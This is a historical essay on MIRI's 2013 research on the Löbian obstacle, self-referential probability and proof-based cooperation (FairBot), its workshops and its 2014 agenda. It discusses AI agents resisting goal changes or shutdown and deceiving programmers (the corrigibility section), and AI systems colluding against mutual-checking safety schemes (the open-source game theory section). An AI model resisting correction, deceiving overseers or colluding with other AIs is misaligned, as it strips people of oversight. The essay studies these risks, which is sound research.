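In the tiling paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to trust their own reasoning in other ways. They asked, for example, whether anyone could design a proof system in which an agent that can prove "for every n, I can prove A(n)" can always prove "for every n, A(n)". Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, proved that this is impossible for any consistent system that includes PA and has axioms a program can list.

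In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) takes A(n) to be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The system can show that it proves A(n) for every n. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite check confirms this. If n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). An agent whose system had the desired property could then conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The system would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

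Weaver then looked at an easier kind of trust. Suppose the parent builds an assistant that only searches for proofs and reports that it has proved that 2 and 6 win. The parent cannot act on the report without checking the proof line by line, even though it knows what the check will show. Letting the parent act on a proof that something is provable would help here, but Weaver found cases this does not cover. For example, the parent might prove "either 2 and 6 win, or it is provable that they win" without being able to prove either half.

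Weaver's remedy was a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer from any sentence that the sentence is assertible, but it may not always infer a sentence from the fact that it is assertible. This restriction prevents the contradictions. Weaver showed that a system with suitable axioms for this predicate can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. He then let agents act on "it is assertible that this action wins" just as they would on "this action wins". This solves the problem of the assistant and the related cases.

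A child that acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent has to approve all its future judgements at once. Weaver thought MIRI's two constructions were clever but had a "nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable. His own construction has it too, because it gives the agents an endless series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, each smaller than the one before, which is impossible with ordinary whole numbers. He also suggested avoiding the problem by letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying AI, that could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

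### Does the obstacle matter for real AI?

Nobody at MIRI expected an AI to prove that its actions would be good. The tiling paper does not claim that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI. In the comments on his announcement of the draft, Yudkowsky conceded that the problem might be shallow, and that people able to build AI might solve it as a side effect of other work.

Yudkowsky justified studying the idealised problem by analogy with chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion. But he argued that someone who can't describe even the unlimited program is confused about chess and has no hope of writing a practical one. He admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy held. It assumes that the idealised problem has the same structure as the real one, which his critics doubted.

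He also argued for proofs on the grounds that an AI that rewrites itself a billion times will almost certainly fail if each rewrite carries a small independent risk. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because everything that follows from true axioms is true, however long the chain. Fallenstein said in the interview that a risk below one in 100 billion at each step would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Experiments could not give such confidence, because the AI would by then be far more powerful than anything its designers could simulate.

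Steinhardt, the Stanford graduate student who disputed MIRI's strategy in October, objected that there were other ways to limit the total risk. He would have started with martingales, a tool from probability theory that can bound the chance of failure over very long periods even when every step is uncertain. Fallenstein agreed that this allowed slightly larger risks on some steps, but answered that the AI would still need extreme confidence about most of its rewrites. Designers could use martingales to work out how much risk was acceptable, but they would still need a way to get the risk that low.

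In an online discussion after the interview, Steinhardt gave two examples against the obstacle itself. He said that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem. He also said that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for every program, and that an AI could choose successors that were easy to verify.

Christiano conceded that one of his own results was less important than Muehlhauser had claimed. But he thought Steinhardt had missed the point about human reasoning. If people can reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, he argued, there is probably some formal account of how they do it, and nobody had one. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human reasoning was reliable enough anyway, because a person who tried to make a billion changes to their own brain would probably end up with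 different values or stop after far fewer changes.

Fallenstein's answer on program analysis was stronger. Existing methods work by following what a particular program does. The designers of a first AI cannot follow what its millionth successor will do, because they would not understand that successor's design. They have to argue instead that each AI builds only safe successors, and the first AI must be able to use the same argument about the second. That requires the first AI to trust its successor's reasoning in general, which is where Löb's theorem applies.

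This shows that the obstacle differs from the familiar limits on analysing programs, but not that a real AI would encounter it. When Steinhardt asked for a concrete example, Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could yet write down a general AI.

In the interview, Muehlhauser had raised the concern that formal verification takes too much labour to cover a complicated system. Fallenstein expected future AIs to do that labour, and AI systems' recent success at proving theorems gives that prediction some support. But Fallenstein also imagined a designed AI whose intuitions about code would translate easily into proofs, and developers have instead trained systems whose inner workings they did not design. The 2013 results give no method for proving that such a system's successor will share its goals.

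### From proofs to probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only a very crude extension to agents that maximise expected utility, which weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. Unlike a proved theorem, a probable statement can become improbable when an agent gets new evidence. A parent therefore can't simply adopt its child's conclusions, since the two may have different evidence. The paper also left open how an agent with limited computing power should judge a successor. Such an agent can't search for the best successor, and accepting any that is good enough sets too low a standard.

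MIRI's researchers kept working on the logical version for some time. In 2015, Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a paper that applied the polymorphism idea in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. It was one of three papers reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a later MIRI summer workshop, reports that the existing solutions handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". Researchers found it hard to see exactly what was wrong with the solutions because they worked on the available examples.

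In March 2025 Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport returned to the question of trust in successors for agents that maximise expected utility, which the 2013 tiling paper had left open.

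## What did the workshops produce, and how did they lead to the 2014 agenda?

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013, after a trial in November 2012. Participants found a way for a formal language to describe its own probabilities, and worked out how programs that read each other's code can cooperate safely. MIRI also hired two of the participants, Nate Soares and Benja (later Benya) Fallenstein, who then wrote its technical agenda of December 2014.

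### Six workshops

The workshops were a cheap test before any hiring. In April 2013, MIRI expected the later ones to have four to eight participants. Three of the four that followed had more than eight, so they may well have cost more than the planned $5,000 each. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the dates, participants and results.

| Dates | Length | Participants | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
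| 11–18 November 2012 | 1 week | 4 | Löbian obstacle | Probabilistic substitute for a truth predicate |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12 | Several open problems | Robust cooperation; progress on parametric polymorphism |
| 8–14 July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical omniscience | A limit on learning general truths of arithmetic |
| 7–13 September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of robust cooperation; new toy problems |
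| 23–29 November 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | Partial results, developed further in December |
| 14–20 December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logic and probability | Seven short technical reports |

All of the workshops took place in Berkeley except the November 2013 one, which FHI hosted in Oxford. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, but no real reasoner meets this assumption.

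At its April workshop, MIRI tried as many problems with as many people as it could, to learn which problems people could make progress on and whom to invite back. Only five of the 12 participants stayed for all three weeks. Steinhardt, who attended in April, argued against MIRI's strategy that October. Wei Dai came to the September workshop.

The main result from July was negative. The participants proved that if a system learns from examples and becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", it can end up giving zero probability to true statements of a more complicated form, "for every number there is another number such that...".

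Results from the earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, the December participants therefore wrote up seven short notes during the workshop and in the days after it, including work on the procrastination paradox and Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories.

Thirty-five researchers attended the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post of assistant professor or above. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and the end of the year and judged 60 of them promising. About half of the 23 applicants who attended had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. They gave up a week or more to attend, which is better evidence that mathematics could attract strangers than Gowers's blog comment.

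### A language that describes its own probabilities

The November 2012 trial started from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in the 1930s, that a consistent language able to express arithmetic can't contain a predicate that correctly picks out its own true sentences. With such a predicate, the language could express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it is false.

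Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different solution in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". According to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can't contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

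The liar paradox also arises for probabilities. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 50%". An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly can't consistently assign any probability to G. If it assigns less than 50%, it knows that G is true and should assign 100%. If it assigns 50% or more, it knows that G is false and should assign 0%.

The paper's solution is to let the agent know its probabilities to any degree of precision short of perfect. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

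If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent can now give G a probability of exactly 50%. It is certain that this probability lies between 49% and 51%, and even between 49.999% and 50.001%, but it isn't certain which side of 50% the probability is on. It gives a 50% chance that the probability is very slightly below 50%, and therefore gives G 50%, as it should.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a consistent assignment of this kind exists but not how to compute one. It also did not remove the Löbian obstacle, which was the reason for the workshop. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reported in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that many such obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

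Tarski's theorem still limits which probability functions arithmetic can define. Arithmetic can't define one that gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1, because the definition would also define truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explores which probability functions remain definable.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 2.

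Unlike people, computer programs can read each other's source code before they move. Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but such a program defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code. Simulating the opponent is no better, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot. But two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate:

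1. Suppose PA proves that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
3. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem, which stops an AI from trusting a successor it builds, here lets two unrelated programs each prove that the other will cooperate. The programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems.

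Vladimir Slepnev had already proved this result in an unpublished draft. The April workshop built on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire. The resulting paper developed a general theory of such programs and introduced PrudentBot, which corrects a weakness of FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely gain a point by defecting. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

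PrudentBot has to look for this extra proof in a stronger system, PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because if PA were inconsistent it would prove everything.

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so it may never stop. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and proved that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and all of them got it wrong at first. No one yet knows how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists a closely related question as an open problem for mathematicians.

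Other researchers have used the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the FairBot proof in work on groups of AI agents. In 2026, a project called ModalAgents formalized Barasz and colleagues' theory in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) did the same for programs with limited proof length.

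Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when Critch's program plays its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch's program defects and the mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Critch's program never cooperates with a defector, which rules out the reverse outcome.

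They studied cooperation for nearly the opposite reason MIRI did in 2013. Some safety methods use one AI to check or argue against another, and these methods fail if the two AIs collude. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. A designer who wants AI systems to report each other may therefore want to limit what those systems can learn about each other.

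### Muehlhauser's assessment

In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI that year as it had from 2000 to 2012 combined. He called this judgment subjective, and the earlier total was low, consisting of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than the 2013 workshops did, but had left most of it unpublished.

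The workshops identified people to hire and introduced many researchers to the subject, but these researchers did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. Nearly all the participants were under 30 and had published little. More experienced people would have known more of the related results and how to write a paper that passes review. The leading researchers whom MIRI wanted as collaborators often complained that its work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that following it would take more effort than they were willing to make.

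Another lesson weakens the April argument for mathematics. MIRI had expected mathematicians to be useful whether or not they cared about AI. Muehlhauser still wrote in his review that people who don't care about AI can do much of the work, and he had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky described. But he also found that the people who contributed most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. Others could work all day on something closely related that had "no discernable value to FAI theory".

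MIRI had little research capacity of its own. It ended 2013 with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that good administrators are easier to find than good researchers and can save researchers' time. But it left most of the year's mathematics dependent on people who worked or studied elsewhere.

### From open problems to an agenda

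To interest researchers, MIRI also published descriptions of its open problems in 2013. These covered decision theory, tiling agents, robust cooperation and "naturalized induction", which concerns how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. The tiling paper alone took about two months of researchers' time, so for naturalized induction Yudkowsky put his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into blog posts.

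The workshops worked well as a way of finding staff. Soares and Fallenstein joined MIRI in April 2014. Fallenstein had attended four of the five 2013 workshops. Soares, then at Google, had studied textbooks from a reading list that MIRI put online in March 2013, and learned enough mathematics to attend the December workshop. LaVictoire, Critch, Jessica Taylor and Abram Demski also attended workshops in 2013 and later worked at MIRI.

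The workshops were less successful at getting newcomers to do research. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that people found it hard to contribute unless they had already followed the work for a long time. MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, in May, and invited only veterans. Meanwhile, outreach by others had led AI researchers to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do. MIRI promised to publish an overview.

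Muehlhauser also wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new strategy and could now expand. The evidence was that researchers had made progress in many areas and had not run out of things to do. This shows that the problems were tractable, but is little evidence that solving them would make AI safer. MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, up from ten in 2013, but Muehlhauser thought the research programme had grown less than he intended.

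Soares and Fallenstein completed the agenda in December 2014. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and this word replaced "Friendly". They chose problems that met four conditions:

- Researchers could make progress immediately, without a working design for a smarter-than-human AI.
- Few people were already studying the problem. This ruled out program verification, for example.
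- A solution would help with building aligned systems in particular, rather than with making AI more capable.
- Researchers could not safely leave the problem to an earlier AI.

The last condition partly answers Karnofsky's advice to wait for better AI tools. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that AI would eventually do much of the work. But they thought it unsafe to ask an AI to work out how to remove its own reasons to deceive its programmers.

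Four of the six topics came largely from the work of 2013:

| Topic in the agenda | Question | Related problem from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Naturalized induction |
| Decision theory | How should an agent judge actions that it will not in fact take? | Robust cooperation |
| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason about statements it can't yet prove or refute? | Logical omniscience |
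| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | Tiling agents |
| Error tolerance | How can programmers correct an agent that has reasons to resist? | None at the workshops |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what to value? | None at the workshops |

Robust cooperation belongs under decision theory because standard causal reasoning handles copies poorly. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, this reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, even though the copy is certain to do whatever the agent does. A better theory would determine what follows if the agent cooperates, including when the other program is written in a different language or matches the agent only 98% of the time. FairBot avoids some of this problem by reasoning about what its opponent provably does.

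Error tolerance was the main addition. Soares and Fallenstein expected an agent with almost any goal to resist having it changed, because a changed agent would no longer pursue it. They wanted "corrigible" agents, which reason as if they might be dangerously flawed and so accept correction. Penalising deception would not be enough, because a clever agent could mislead people in ways the definition of deception missed. Their test case was an agent that should shut down when somebody presses a button, but have no reason to cause or prevent the pressing.

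Value specification fell into the category MIRI had called philosophy problems in April 2013. The 2014 agenda approached it through value learning, but most of the agenda's tractable questions were still about making an agent reliably pursue a goal, whatever that goal was.

### How the agenda fared

In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside review of this work. MIRI submitted five results from 2015 and 2016, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the papers. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer who had attended two of the 2013 workshops, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda.

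Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research it might fund. It likened MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, which strengthens this objection.

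The review left out the 2013 work, so its sample was not a fair test of that work. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff, partly to avoid judging papers that Christiano, one of its advisers, had helped to write. Two of the other advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had opposed MIRI's strategy in 2013. But the outside academics were also mostly unimpressed, except by Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL. MIRI had predicted this reaction and said it would be likely whether or not the work was good.

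Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It was unsure of its verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic. It also wanted to bring more researchers and a wider range of approaches into the field, and to recognise MIRI's early work on defining the problem. MIRI had just started a second agenda based on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out better.

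One of the five results, logical induction, was still unpublished and had no outside review. Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI released it later in 2016. Garrabrant had visited MIRI in 2014 and attended a workshop as a UCLA researcher in May 2015.

Logical induction addresses the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), an earlier MIRI paper, explains why the usual ideal of consistent probabilities is unattainable. That ideal requires a reasoner to give every theorem a probability of 1, and therefore to know the output of every computation in advance. A reasoner could approach the ideal by giving each theorem an arbitrary probability until it finds a proof, but its guesses in the meantime would be worthless.

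A logical inductor also has to make good guesses before a proof arrives. Levine describes it as a market in which each mathematical sentence is a stock and its price is the probability that the reasoner gives it. A slow process keeps proving more theorems. The prices have to be good enough that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. For example, if the first million cases of a pattern turned out true and the price of the next case stayed at 50 percent, a trader could profit by buying. An agent that doesn't yet have a proof could use such prices to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

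Levine's paper also shows that mathematicians are still being asked to work on much of the agenda in 2026. Like MIRI in 2013, it offers open problems to people with no experience in AI safety. FairBot and logical induction take up much of its section on logic and game theory. Its section on agents covers the questions of when an observer can work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, and whether one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. The second question is close to the 2014 agenda's problem of finding, within an AI's own model of the world, the things a goal refers to.

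The other half of Levine's paper is about how neural networks represent concepts and which algorithms training selects. The 2014 agenda had no counterpart to this, since it dealt with how an ideal agent should reason. Levine also wants mathematicians to find out how trained systems reason.
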